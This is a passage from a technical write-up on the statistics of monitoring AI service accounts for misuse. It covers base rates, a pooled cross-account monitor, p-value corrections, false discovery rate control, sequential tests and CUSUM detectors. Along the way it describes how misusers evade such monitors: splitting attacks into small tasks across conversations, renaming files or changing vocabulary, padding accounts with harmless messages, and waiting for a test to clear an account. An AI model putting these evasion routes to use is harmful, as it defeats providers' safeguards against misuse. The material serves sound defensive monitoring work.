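The number of accounts a provider bans is an unreliable measure of how common misuse is, because a growing customer base, better detection or stricter enforcement would also raise it. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The January 2026 edition of the same page reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. Misuse is unlikely to have become eight times as common in half a year.

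The totals also combine very different offences. Anthropic can ban an account for any breach of its policies, including use from a region where it doesn't offer its services. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse drew on 832 accounts banned for breaking its cyber rules in the year to March 2026. Even if the study left out some such bans, the overall total is far too large to use as a base rate for hacking.

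The number of bans depends on the alert threshold. If the invented service banned every account that triggered an alert, it would ban about 8,500 accounts a month under the any-flag rule and 244 under the three-flag rule, even though it would have 100 misusers in both cases. Careful review before each ban would prevent most mistaken bans, but the count would still leave out every misuser who never triggered an alert. User reports have similar weaknesses. Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of violating content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

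### Benchmark precision at one misuser in 10,000

Published tests contain far more misuse than real traffic probably does, so their precision figures need recalculating. Peak + Accumulation, the phrase-matching rule by Corll, caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly blocked 1.20% of benign conversations. Magnet, the capability inventory by Isak and Dressman, caught 75.0%, and its published results imply a false-positive rate of about 3.6%. The table applies these rates, and those of the two detectors that Magnet competed against, to a population with one misuser in 10,000:

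| Detector | Attacks in the test set | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | False positives per million benign units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Peak + Accumulation | 1 in 18 | 81.5% | 0.75% | 12,000 |
| Each session alone | 1 in 2 | 96.2% | 0.25% | 17,900 |
| Magnet | 1 in 2 | 95.5% | 0.21% | 35,700 |
| 20 most suspicious messages | 1 in 2 | 94.5% | 0.17% | 41,700 |

The detector with the highest precision at the common base rate had the lowest in its own test, because its test set contained a much smaller share of attacks. Corll takes the 81.5% as a sign that the phrase patterns are specific enough for production use. A larger test set with the same share of attacks would give the same misleading precision, though Corll suggests that base-rate effects would matter more in a small test.

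The recalculation assumes that error rates on real accounts would match the benchmark rates, but this is doubtful, and the real rates could be lower or higher. Some of the benign scenarios in the Magnet test were failed attack attempts, which probably resemble misuse more than ordinary conversations do, so Magnet's false-positive rate might be lower on real customers. Corll's rates apply to single conversations. If a benign account had ten conversations a month, each with an independent 1.20% risk of a false alert, its chance of at least one would be about 11%. Precision would then fall to around 0.08% if each misuser had only one harmful conversation.

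The small test sets add further uncertainty. Magnet's false-positive rate comes from six errors in 168 benign scenarios, so its recalculated precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.6%. The differences between the three detectors in that test are well within this range. Even if Magnet had made no errors, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.8% by the rule of three, which corresponds to a precision of only 0.4%. At this base rate, a detector with 90% recall needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 for half its alerts to be correct. Confirming that rate would take at least 33,000 benign accounts with no false alerts.

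### When benign traffic changes the detector

Error rates measured at one base rate can be used in Bayes' rule at another only if they don't change with the base rate. This assumption is reasonable for a monitor that scores every conversation separately, because other people's messages don't affect its scores. It is less safe for a monitor that pools evidence from many accounts, like the one Brown and colleagues published in May 2026.

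The system first uses an ordinary monitor, a language model that scores each request from 0 to 1. An embedding model then turns the conversation so far into a list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar lists. The system adds the conversation to the closest existing cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores earlier suspicious conversations without duplicates.

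In a second check, a language model reads evidence from several accounts together and allows or refuses the new request. This check runs if the request looks suspicious by itself or if there is enough evidence in the cluster. The evidence is enough when the sum of the cluster's $k$ highest scores exceeds a threshold and at least $k$ earlier conversations scored above a minimum. Most requests never reach the second check, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The clusters also raise the base rate for the second check, since misuse should be much more common in a suspicious cluster than in traffic as a whole.

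For the test, one model divided cybersecurity exercises into small tasks and gave the tasks to other models in separate conversations. Brown and colleagues mixed these conversations with harmless traffic from coding and web agents. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
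|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled, less strict about false positives | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Pooling helped at both levels of traffic. For the last row, the paper states that the standard monitor would need a false-positive rate of 9.01% to match the recall. It also gives that monitor a recall of 68.3% in the same comparison, so it is unclear which recall the 9.01% corresponds to.

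Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic grows. The decline is easier to see at a given recall. Catching about 85% of campaigns meant refusing something in roughly 3% of benign conversations when there were 10 for every harmful one, and in 4.3% when there were 100. The leads in recall, 6 to 12 percentage points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier, don't show the decline directly because they are at different false-positive rates.

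This may be because more harmless conversations end up in the same clusters as the attacks. Six testers who spent two months trying to defeat the monitor found that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false positives. They also found that an attacker could delay detection by renaming files or changing vocabulary, which spread one attack over several clusters. Brown and colleagues responded by letting the monitor draw on several related clusters at once and by removing duplicates. The pooled monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attempt under different user IDs.

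The campaign figures give only an upper limit on precision, because recall is measured per campaign and the false-positive rate per conversation. At 100 benign conversations per harmful one and a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor interrupts about 1.5 benign conversations for each harmful conversation in the traffic. Even if it interrupted every harmful conversation, only about 40% of the interrupted conversations would be harmful. At 10,000 to one, the limit would be below 0.7% with the same error rates, and the trend between ratios of 10 and 100 suggests that those rates would get worse.

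## Corrections for testing many messages and many accounts

Misuse monitoring produces many false alerts partly because it tests so many messages and accounts. Even when each test has only a small risk of error, some errors are to be expected across many tests. Statisticians call this problem *multiple testing*. The usual remedy is a *correction*, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

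Misuse monitoring runs many tests because an account sends many messages, a service has many accounts, and each message may pass through separate classifiers for fraud, hacking and other harms. No single correction suits all three sources of tests. Under the any-flag rule, one false flag causes a false alert, so the provider has to limit the chance of even one false flag within an account. Across accounts, a false alert about one customer doesn't make the alert about the next customer less accurate, so the share of alerts that are false may matter more than the chance of even one false alert. Rechecking an account after every message also adds tests, but it needs different methods.

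### P-values for accounts

These corrections work on *p-values*. An account's p-value is the probability that a benign account would score at least as high. If flags are independent, 8,393 of the invented service's million benign accounts get at least one flag in a month and 18 get at least four. The p-value is therefore 0.0084 for an account with one flag and 0.000018 for an account with four. A p-value is different from the probability that a flagged account is benign, which is about 99% for accounts with at least one flag.

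A real provider has no such table, but it can compare each account with a calibration set, a held-out group of accounts that it believes to be benign. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe software that does this with *conformal p-values*. If the calibration accounts have scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$, an account with score $s$ has the p-value

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

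If four of 9,999 calibration accounts score at least as high as a new account, the new account's p-value is (4 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0005. Adding 1 to both counts includes the new account itself and keeps the p-value above zero. The method works because a new benign account is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 10,000. Its chance of being in the top five is therefore 5 in 10,000, whatever classifier and aggregation rule produced the scores.

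The argument requires the new account and the calibration accounts to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they differ only by chance. If customers have started running agents since the provider collected its calibration set, new accounts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration accounts.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies to the average across all benign accounts, not to each kind of benign account. If the invented service alerts at two flags, its overall false-positive rate is just under 0.1%, but the rate for heavy accounts is 9%. To give heavy accounts the promised rate, the provider has to compare them with other heavy accounts.

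### Many messages in one account

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. If the invented service accepts a false alert on 0.05% of benign accounts a month, an account with $n$ messages gets a message threshold that flags a share $0.0005/n$ of harmless messages. The *Šidák correction* uses the exact formula for independent flags instead. For an acceptable account rate $\alpha$, the two message rates are

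$$p_{\text{Bonferroni}} = \frac{\alpha}{n}, \qquad p_{\text{Šidák}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}.$$

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections both follow from the formulas Gao gives for the risk over a whole run. Bonferroni sets the upper limit $np$ equal to $\alpha$, and Šidák sets $1-(1-p)^n$ equal to $\alpha$. For a light account, Bonferroni allows one false flag in 40,000 messages and Šidák allows one in 39,990. The difference is trivial, and Bonferroni remains valid however the flags depend on each other, so a provider has little reason to use Šidák here.

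A stricter message threshold also misses more harmful messages. How many more depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of the invented service's harmless and harmful messages follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the original threshold flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages and half of the harmful ones, as before.

| Invented service, 0.05% account rate | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages flagged | Four-message misuser caught |
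|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Light account, 20 messages | 1 in 40,000 | 37% | 84% |
| Regular account, 300 messages | 1 in 600,000 | 18% | 54% |
| Heavy account, 5,000 messages | 1 in 10 million | 7% | 25% |

Without the correction, the any-flag rule would catch this misuser 94% of the time. The correction reduces false positives from about 8,400 to 500 a month, still many more than the 43 under the volume-adjusted flag counts. But the corrected rule catches more brief misuse than those counts, which caught 69% of it in a light account and 5% in a heavy one.

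Bonferroni also gives misusers a reason to pad their accounts with harmless messages. The misuser in the light account could cut the chance of an alert from 84% to 25% by sending another 4,980 of them. Like the maximum, the corrected rule gives no weight to messages that score just below the threshold.

### Combining weak evidence

*Fisher's method* adds up the evidence from all the messages. Each message first gets its own p-value $p_i$, the share of harmless messages that score at least as high. The combined statistic is

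$$T = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

If the account is benign and its messages are independent, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value for the account. The *harmonic mean p-value*, which Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, proposed as a complement to Fisher's method, is

$$\mathring p = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/p_i}.$$

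The smallest p-values dominate this average, though several small ones affect it more than a single one does. The table applies all three methods to a light account with 20 messages. At the 0.05% limit, an alert requires a combined p-value of at most 0.0005.

| P-values of the 20 messages | Bonferroni | Harmonic mean | Fisher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One of 0.00001, the rest 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
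| Five of 0.0001, the rest 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.000000007 |
| All 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0000000007 |

Fisher's method is the only one that detects an account whose messages are all mildly suspicious, but it is also the only one that misses an account with a single very suspicious message. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) starts from a 1954 result that every reasonable method of combining p-values is the best one against some alternative hypothesis, so a provider should choose a method based on the misuse it expects. Fisher's method suits a decomposition attack in which every step looks slightly odd. Wilson acknowledges that the harmonic mean may be no better than Bonferroni for detecting one dangerous request among ordinary messages.

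Fisher's method relies heavily on the p-values being independent. A harmless user might send the same message 20 times because the connection keeps failing. If that message has a p-value of 0.1 (one harmless message in ten has a p-value that low or lower), Fisher's method gives the account a p-value of about 1 in 180,000. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that, in general, a combined p-value that assumes independence also tests that assumption. An alert may therefore mean only that the user's messages resemble each other, as most people's do.

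The harmonic mean tolerates positive correlation much better, but it isn't exact either. *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that treating it as a p-value produces too many false positives even when the tests are independent, and that no fixed multiplier corrects this for every number of tests. The excess is small at strict levels. For a million tests, Wilson's table of corrected cutoffs replaces 0.001 with about 0.00098. Protecting against every possible kind of dependence requires a much larger correction. According to *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020), the cutoff must be divided by about $1.7\ln n$ when the number of tests, $n$, is at least 100, which makes a heavy account's cutoff about 14 times stricter.

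Wilson has also corrected the original paper, which used too lenient a cutoff for subsets of the tests. The correction doesn't affect a single test of a whole account, but a provider that then searches the account for the conversation responsible would need the corrected cutoff.

Fisher's method also has a problem if the provider keeps only flags, not scores. An unflagged message then has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to $T$, but it still adds two degrees of freedom. With the chi-squared table, an alert in the invented service would require five flags on a light account and about 570 on a heavy one. The exact calculation requires two and five. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) found the same weakness in computer network data that included a real exercise by hired attackers. Fisher's method with ordinary p-values failed completely. The best alternative used *mid-p-values*, which count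 only half the probability of the observed result. It ranked the attackers' four computers 2nd, 384th, 550th and 1,079th.

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by treating $T$ or $\mathring p$ as an aggregation rule. It would compute the statistic for whole benign accounts of similar size and use those values to give each new account a conformal p-value. The calibration data then include the dependence between a benign user's messages. The formula still affects which misuse the monitor catches, but not whether the stated false-positive rate is right.

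### Two error rates across accounts

With one p-value per account, the provider has to correct for a million tests. The *familywise error rate* is the chance of at least one false alert among all of them. To keep it below 5%, the Bonferroni correction limits each benign account's risk of a false alert to 1 in 20 million. With exact p-values for each size of account, the invented service would then alert at three flags for light accounts, four for regular ones and nine for heavy ones. Because flags come in whole numbers, the actual error rate is even lower, at about one false alert in twenty years.

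The usual misusers, with 25 flags each, would still trigger alerts, but the four-message misuser would trigger one only 31% of the time in a light account and practically never in a heavy one. Missing these cases might be sensible if every alert went straight to the police, but it is harder to justify if a reviewer can clear a false alert in a few minutes.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a less demanding target. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of $V/R$, where $R$ is the number of alerts and $V$ is the number of false ones. The ratio counts as zero if there are no alerts. One use the paper gives is screening, where a large share of false leads would burden the follow-up work. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of possibly fraudulent payments, which someone has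 to review and perhaps discuss with the customer.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the $m$ accounts by p-value, from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}$.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate $q$ and find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}q$.
3. Alert on the first $k$ accounts, including any whose own p-value was above its limit.

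If no account meets its limit, there are no alerts. In Benjamini and Hochberg's example, a trial of two heart attack treatments involved 15 comparisons. With the Bonferroni correction at 5%, only the three comparisons with the smallest p-values were significant. With their procedure, the fourth was also significant. It was a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095, below its limit of $\frac{4}{15}\times 0.05$, about 0.013.

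For the invented service, take a $q$ of 20% and p-values that compare each account with benign accounts of every size:

| Flags in the invented service | P-value | Accounts with at least this many | Limit | Within limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4 | 0.000018 | 118 | 0.000024 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00014 | 244 | 0.000049 | No |
| 2 | 0.00094 | 1,043 | 0.00021 | No |
| 1 | 0.0084 | 8,493 | 0.0017 | No |

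The procedure therefore alerts on the 118 accounts with four or more flags, of which 18 (15%) are benign. Multiplying a p-value by the number of accounts estimates how many benign accounts score at least that high. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that their procedure finds the most lenient threshold at which this estimate, divided by the number of alerts, is at most $q$. With a threshold of three flags, the ratio would be 144 out of 244, or 59%.

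Comparing each account with others of similar size works better. The thresholds become two flags for light accounts, three for regular ones and six for heavy ones, and they produce only about two false positives.

The false discovery rate is closely related to precision. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, studied the expected share of alerts that are false when there is at least one alert. For a fixed threshold and independent, identically distributed tests, this positive false discovery rate equals the probability that an alerted account is benign, which is one minus precision. The two rates are practically the same in a service with about 100 alerts every month. They can differ greatly for a classifier that detects a rare harm, because months without alerts count as zero in the false discovery rate. If such a classifier raised alerts in only a quarter of months, a false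 discovery rate of 20% could mean that 80% of the alerts were false in months with alerts.

Both rates are also averages. With a threshold of four flags, the false share in the invented service would vary by chance alone between about 8% and 21% in most months. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops limits on the actual share of false selections, for people who need a stronger guarantee than an average.

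A false discovery rate also doesn't describe the individual accounts near the threshold. Storey's *q-value* for an account is the lowest false discovery rate at which the account would still be selected. An account with exactly four flags has a q-value of 15%, yet nearly all such accounts are benign, since the service's misusers have about 25 flags. A threshold of six flags for everyone would remove almost all the false positives and still catch every misuser. The procedure doesn't find this threshold because it maximises the number of alerts within the limit and uses no information about what misuse looks like.

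### When accounts are not independent

The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a high score on one benign account makes high scores on others more likely. For any other dependence, they showed that it is enough to replace $q$ with

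$$\frac{q}{1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m}.$$

With a million accounts, the denominator is about 14.4, so a 20% target becomes 1.4%. In the invented service, this would raise the threshold from four flags to six, which happens to be an improvement. If the misusers had fewer flags, the stricter target would miss more of them.

Conformal p-values depend on each other because they share a calibration set. If the calibration accounts happen to have unusually low scores, every new account looks more suspicious. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive, so the ordinary procedure remains valid, provided the benign accounts are independent of one another and of the calibration set.

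A provider might use Fisher's method to test whether a large group of accounts contains any misuse, but the test gives too many false alarms when the accounts share a calibration set. If the group is three times as large as the calibration set, Bates and colleagues calculate that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the error rate is at least about 72%.

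Real accounts can be linked in other ways too. A harmless prompt that spreads on social media could cause the same false flag on thousands of accounts in one day. Even if the average false discovery rate stays within its limit, most months would then have few false flags and an occasional month would have very many.

### The resolution problem

The smallest possible conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a small calibration set can make every alert impossible. Suppose the invented service wants 100 alerts among its million accounts at a false discovery rate of 20%. The hundredth account needs a p-value of at most

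$$\frac{100}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 0.2 = 0.00002,$$

which requires about 50,000 benign calibration accounts. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, reach the same figure from a general rule. To do about as well as if the distribution of benign scores were known exactly, the provider needs roughly $m/(kq)$ calibration accounts, where $k$ is the number of detectable misusers.

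With only 10,000 calibration accounts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, and the procedure can't select any accounts until 500 have that value. Even if all 100 misusers scored higher than every calibration account, and about 100 benign accounts did so by chance, the total would be only about 200. In nearly every month there would therefore be no alerts, however blatant the misuse.

Fifty thousand calibration accounts is also a bare minimum. If only 90 misusers outscore the whole calibration set, at least ten benign accounts must also do so to reach the 100. In more than a third of months, fewer than ten would, and the service would raise no alerts. Undetected misusers in the calibration set can also prevent alerts, because their high scores make other misusers look normal. At the service's base rate, 50,000 randomly chosen accounts would include about five misusers. Reviewers should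 therefore check the highest-scoring calibration accounts before the provider relies on them.

Smaller calibration sets are enough when anomalies are common. Hennhöfer and colleagues used 1,000 calibration observations on a standard anomaly-detection dataset and caught 99% of the anomalies. Of the observations they flagged, 18% were false alarms, against a target of 20%. By Mary and Roquain's rule, a set of that size works if at least one test observation in 200 is a detectable anomaly. Misuse in the invented service is 50 times rarer than that, so 1,000 calibration observations would not satisfy the rule there.

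Two sensible refinements make the problem worse. Comparing accounts only with others of their own size leaves too few for calibration, because the invented service has just 10,000 heavy accounts and a single month can't supply 50,000 benign ones. The second refinement gives more weight to calibration accounts that resemble current traffic. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that the smallest p-value an account can get then equals its own share of the total weight. If an account has ten times the average weight and is compared with 50,000 others, its p-value can't go below about 0.0002, which is ten times the required cutoff.

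Randomising the p-value below that floor preserves the guarantee, but the account in the example would then pass the cutoff only one time in ten, even with an extreme score. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores, which allows p-values of any size. This restored detection in their experiments, but it loses the exact guarantee, and the smallest p-values come from a part of the curve with almost no data. The Poisson and beta-binomial models have the same weakness, since their smallest p-values depend heavily on the correlation the provider assumes between flags.

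### Many kinds of harm

If ten classifiers each wrongly alert on 0.05% of benign accounts, up to 0.5% of benign accounts get an alert from at least one of them. To keep the total at or below 0.05%, a Bonferroni correction would limit each classifier to 0.005%. The limits needn't be equal, and a provider could reasonably allow more false positives for biological weapons than for spam.

Easy cases can lower the overall false discovery rate enough to hide bad performance elsewhere. For example, if 1,000 spam alerts are correct and 100 alerts about biological weapons are false, only 9% of all the alerts are false. It is safer to apply the procedure to each kind of harm separately. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that this also controls the overall rate, as long as each group of tests is large and contains some real cases. For rare harms, a group may contain no real cases. If ten independent categories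 contained no misuse and each had a 20% limit on its false discovery rate, the chance of a false alert in at least one could reach 89%.

A provider may also have several detectors for the same harm. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) uses Fisher's method to merge detectors of unusual inputs into one score. Detectors that score the same message will usually share some errors, so the provider should again calibrate the merged score on benign accounts instead of relying on the chi-squared table.

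### Whether a correction is needed

If reviewers examine the 100 highest-scoring accounts each month, a correction that treats all accounts alike doesn't change which accounts they examine. Converting scores to p-values with one calibration set keeps the accounts in the same order, apart from ties, and so does multiplying every p-value by a million. According to the manual for Storey's software, estimating the false discovery rate from such pooled p-values is equivalent to setting a threshold on the raw scores.

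This may be part of why AI providers don't appear to mention these corrections when describing their account monitoring. Recent AI research uses them for other purposes. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), for example, applies a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit when one language model searches for unusual behaviours in another.

The objection is correct when the number of reviews is fixed and all accounts have the same number of messages. When message counts differ, correcting for them changes the accounts' ranking. A light account with two flags has a p-value of 0.000002 among accounts of its size, while a heavy account with three flags has one of 0.014. Ranking by the number of flags puts the heavy account first, although its flags are far easier to explain by chance.

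How reviewers rank accounts can greatly change how many misusers they find. Suppose the 100 misusers of the invented service each send only four harmful messages, from light accounts, and reviewers open 100 accounts a month. Reviewers find about 19 misusers if they open the accounts with the most flags, and about 69 if they open those with the smallest p-values for their size. The advantage would disappear if the misusers worked from heavy accounts, and clustered flags would make the p-values less reliable.

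A correction also helps when the number of reviews can vary. In a month without misuse, everyone on a list fixed at 100 accounts will be innocent. With valid p-values and independent accounts, Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% would have at least an 80% chance of raising no alerts that month.

Error limits matter most for automatic penalties, because no reviewer checks an alert before it affects the customer. But the false discovery rate is a poor limit for these penalties, because it allows more false alerts when there are more true ones. If the invented service had 1,000 misusers instead of 100, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would fall from four flags to three, and the number of innocent accounts suspended would rise from 18 to 144. An attacker could cause this deliberately by opening many disposable accounts and misusing them openly. A provider that suspends accounts automatically should instead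 limit each benign account's risk of suspension, because that limit stays the same however many other customers misuse the service.

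## Accounts that are checked again after every message

The thresholds described so far mostly assume that each account is checked once, at the end of a month. Providers usually want to act sooner, so their software recomputes the score after every message. For some rules, such as a limit on the number of flags in a month, this gives the same false positives as a single check. The count can only rise, so an account that reaches three flags on the 10th still has at least three on the 30th. Constant checking can add false positives when a score can also fall, because an account may look suspicious at one moment and normal later.

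This can happen under the volume-adjusted thresholds because the number of flags needed for an alert rises with the number of messages. At the 0.05% limit, one flag is enough for an account that has sent up to 5 messages, while a heavy account needs five flags by the end of the month. Suppose a heavy account's only flag is a false one on its fourth message. The account easily passes a check at the end of the month. But if the software checks after every message, it raises an alert on the fourth, before it can count the 4,996 harmless messages that follow.

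| False positives in the invented service, one month | One check at the end | A check after every message |
|---|---:|---:|
| Light accounts | 1.8 | 451 |
| Regular accounts | 40 | 83 |
| Heavy accounts | 1.7 | 19 |
| Total | 43 | 553 |

Each of these checks meets the 0.05% limit by itself, but together they give a benign heavy account a 0.19% chance of a false alert, because each check is another opportunity to cross the threshold. If scores are continuous and a provider repeats an ordinary 5% significance test on an account's average score forever, every benign account eventually fails it.

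### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the standard solution in the 1940s. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two explanations of the messages so far. If $p(x)$ is the probability of result $x$ for a benign account and $q(x)$ is its probability for a misusing one, the test computes

$$M_n = \frac{q(x_1)}{p(x_1)}\times\frac{q(x_2)}{p(x_2)}\times\dots\times\frac{q(x_n)}{p(x_n)}$$

after each message. It decides for misuse when $M_n$ reaches about $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and clears the account when $M_n$ falls to about $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false-positive rate and $\beta$ the acceptable share of missed misuse. Between those limits it waits for another message.

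Suppose the invented service wants to catch accounts in which a tenth of the messages are harmful, which means the classifier flags about 5% of their messages. A flag is then 500 times as likely from a misusing account as from a benign one (0.05 against 0.0001), so each flag multiplies $M_n$ by 500. Each unflagged message multiplies it by about 0.95. With $\alpha$ at 0.05% and $\beta$ at 10%, the upper limit is 1,800 and the lower limit is about 0.1, so two flags close together trigger an alert and 45 unflagged messages in a row clear the account.

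Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one. But the test assumes that an account is either benign or engaged in misuse from its first message to its last. A misuser could send 45 harmless messages, wait for the test to clear the account and then start. A provider therefore can't stop watching an account just because it has crossed the lower limit.

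### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Without the lower limit, the test never ends for a benign account, so the provider needs a guarantee that holds however long it runs. *Ville's inequality* (1939) gives one, and is easiest to understand in terms of gambling. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets on each new message that the account is misusing the service, at odds that would be fair if the account were benign. $M_n$ is the sceptic's money after $n$ messages. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large gain is evidence that the account isn't benign.

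A process of this kind, which never goes below zero and has an expected value of at most 1 for a benign account whenever the sceptic stops, is called an *e-process*. Its value at any one time is an *e-value*. For every e-process $E_n$ and a benign account,

$$\Pr\left(E_n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha.$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the bound in terms of fair bets, where the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. With $\alpha$ at 0.05%, the invented service would alert when $M_n$ reaches 2,000. On average, at most 500 of its million benign accounts would get a false alert, however long they stayed.

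If flags are independent, the actual number would be lower still, with fewer than 50 accounts ever reaching 2,000, nearly all of them because of two early false flags. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls Ville's inequality "quite tight" in practice, while *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) warns that the real error rate can be well below $\alpha$. That warning applies to the invented service because two flags in a row take $M_n$ from 1 to 250,000, far past the threshold of 2,000. The 2026 paper also shows how to lower the threshold for a fixed number of messages, but the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues past that number.

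Ville's inequality limits false alerts only for accounts that fit the benign model. The classifier flags 1% of messages from the honest penetration testers in the earlier example. At that rate $M_n$ grows on average, and each tester is certain to trigger an alert eventually. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the inequality also holds for a whole family of benign behaviours. The provider could therefore count any flag rate up to 1% as benign. A flag would then multiply the e-process by only 5. Even a misuser with a new account would need five flags in quick succession to trigger an alert, so someone who sent only four harmful messages would never be caught.

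A lifetime guarantee also makes it harder to catch misuse that starts after a long run of unflagged messages. After a month of 5,000 unflagged messages, a heavy account's $M_n$ is so close to zero that it would need 43 consecutive flags to reach 2,000. If one of the service's usual misusers then took over the account and collected 25 flags, those flags would not trigger an alert.

### A running sum with a floor

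The *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, prevents a long innocent history from hiding later misuse. It subtracts an allowance $\kappa$ from each message score $\sigma_t$, adds the result to a running sum and never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \sigma_t - \kappa).$$

The allowance should be between the typical score of a harmless message and that of a harmful one. Suppose the invented service sets it to 0.3 and alerts when the sum reaches 1.2. Seven messages with these scores would trigger an alert on the last one:

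| Message in the invented service | Score | Score minus 0.3 | CUSUM | Sum without the floor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The floor makes little difference in this example but would matter much more in a longer history. After 100 harmless messages that each score 0.1, the sum without a floor would be −20. If a misuser then sent messages that each score 0.7, it would take 53 of them to trigger an alert, compared with three under the CUSUM.

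A CUSUM can also add the logarithms of Wald's ratios. In the invented service, a flag adds 6.2, an unflagged message subtracts 0.05, and the threshold of 2,000 becomes 7.6. A sum that starts at zero reaches the threshold only after two flags with at most 94 unflagged messages between them. When every score is either a flag or not, the CUSUM is therefore close to a simple sliding window measured in messages instead of days.

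Every benign account that stays open long enough will eventually trigger a CUSUM alert, so the lifetime chance of a false alarm has no useful limit. Designers instead usually measure the *average run length*, the average number of messages before a false alarm. They weigh it against the *detection delay*, the number of messages between the start of misuse and the alert. If flags are independent, the invented service's CUSUM has an average run length of about 1.07 million messages, or 89 false alarms a month across the whole service. The service's usual misuser would trigger an alert after four harmful messages on average, even in a heavy account with years of innocent history. The CUSUM would also catch 69% of people who send only four harmful messages, if they send them close together.

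The CUSUM does about as well as the volume-adjusted thresholds with an added daily rule, which caught the same share of brief misuse and produced roughly 80 false alarms. Both results depend on flags being independent. The 1,000 penetration testers would each trigger the CUSUM slightly more than once a month, adding over 1,100 false alarms to the 89.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises the CUSUM to cases where the provider doesn't know the exact distribution of scores before or after the change. The method starts a new e-process at every message, in case misuse begins there, and combines these e-processes. One example detects a change in the average of a quantity with fixed limits, which would suit message scores between 0 and 1. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of such methods, each basic detector needs only a constant amount of memory,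 so the software doesn't have to reread an account's history after every message.

These detectors have a guaranteed minimum average run length, equal to the threshold before taking logarithms. For the invented service, the guarantee is only 2,000 messages, or 12 days of a heavy account's use, although the true average is over 500 times as long. A provider that relied on the guarantee alone and wanted a million messages between false alarms would raise the threshold to a million. An alert would then take three flags, and the share of four-message misusers caught would fall from 69% to 31%. A provider with enough long benign histories would do better to measure the run length on them.

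### Lifetime and monthly guarantees

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a benign account ever gets a false alert, while the average run length is the mean number of messages before one, so their numbers aren't comparable. A lifetime limit of 0.05% means that at most one benign account in 2,000 ever gets a false alert. With an average run length of 1.07 million messages, a heavy account gets one about every 18 years on average. Because the timing is random, about 5.5% of heavy accounts would get a false alert in any one year, and about 43% within ten years.

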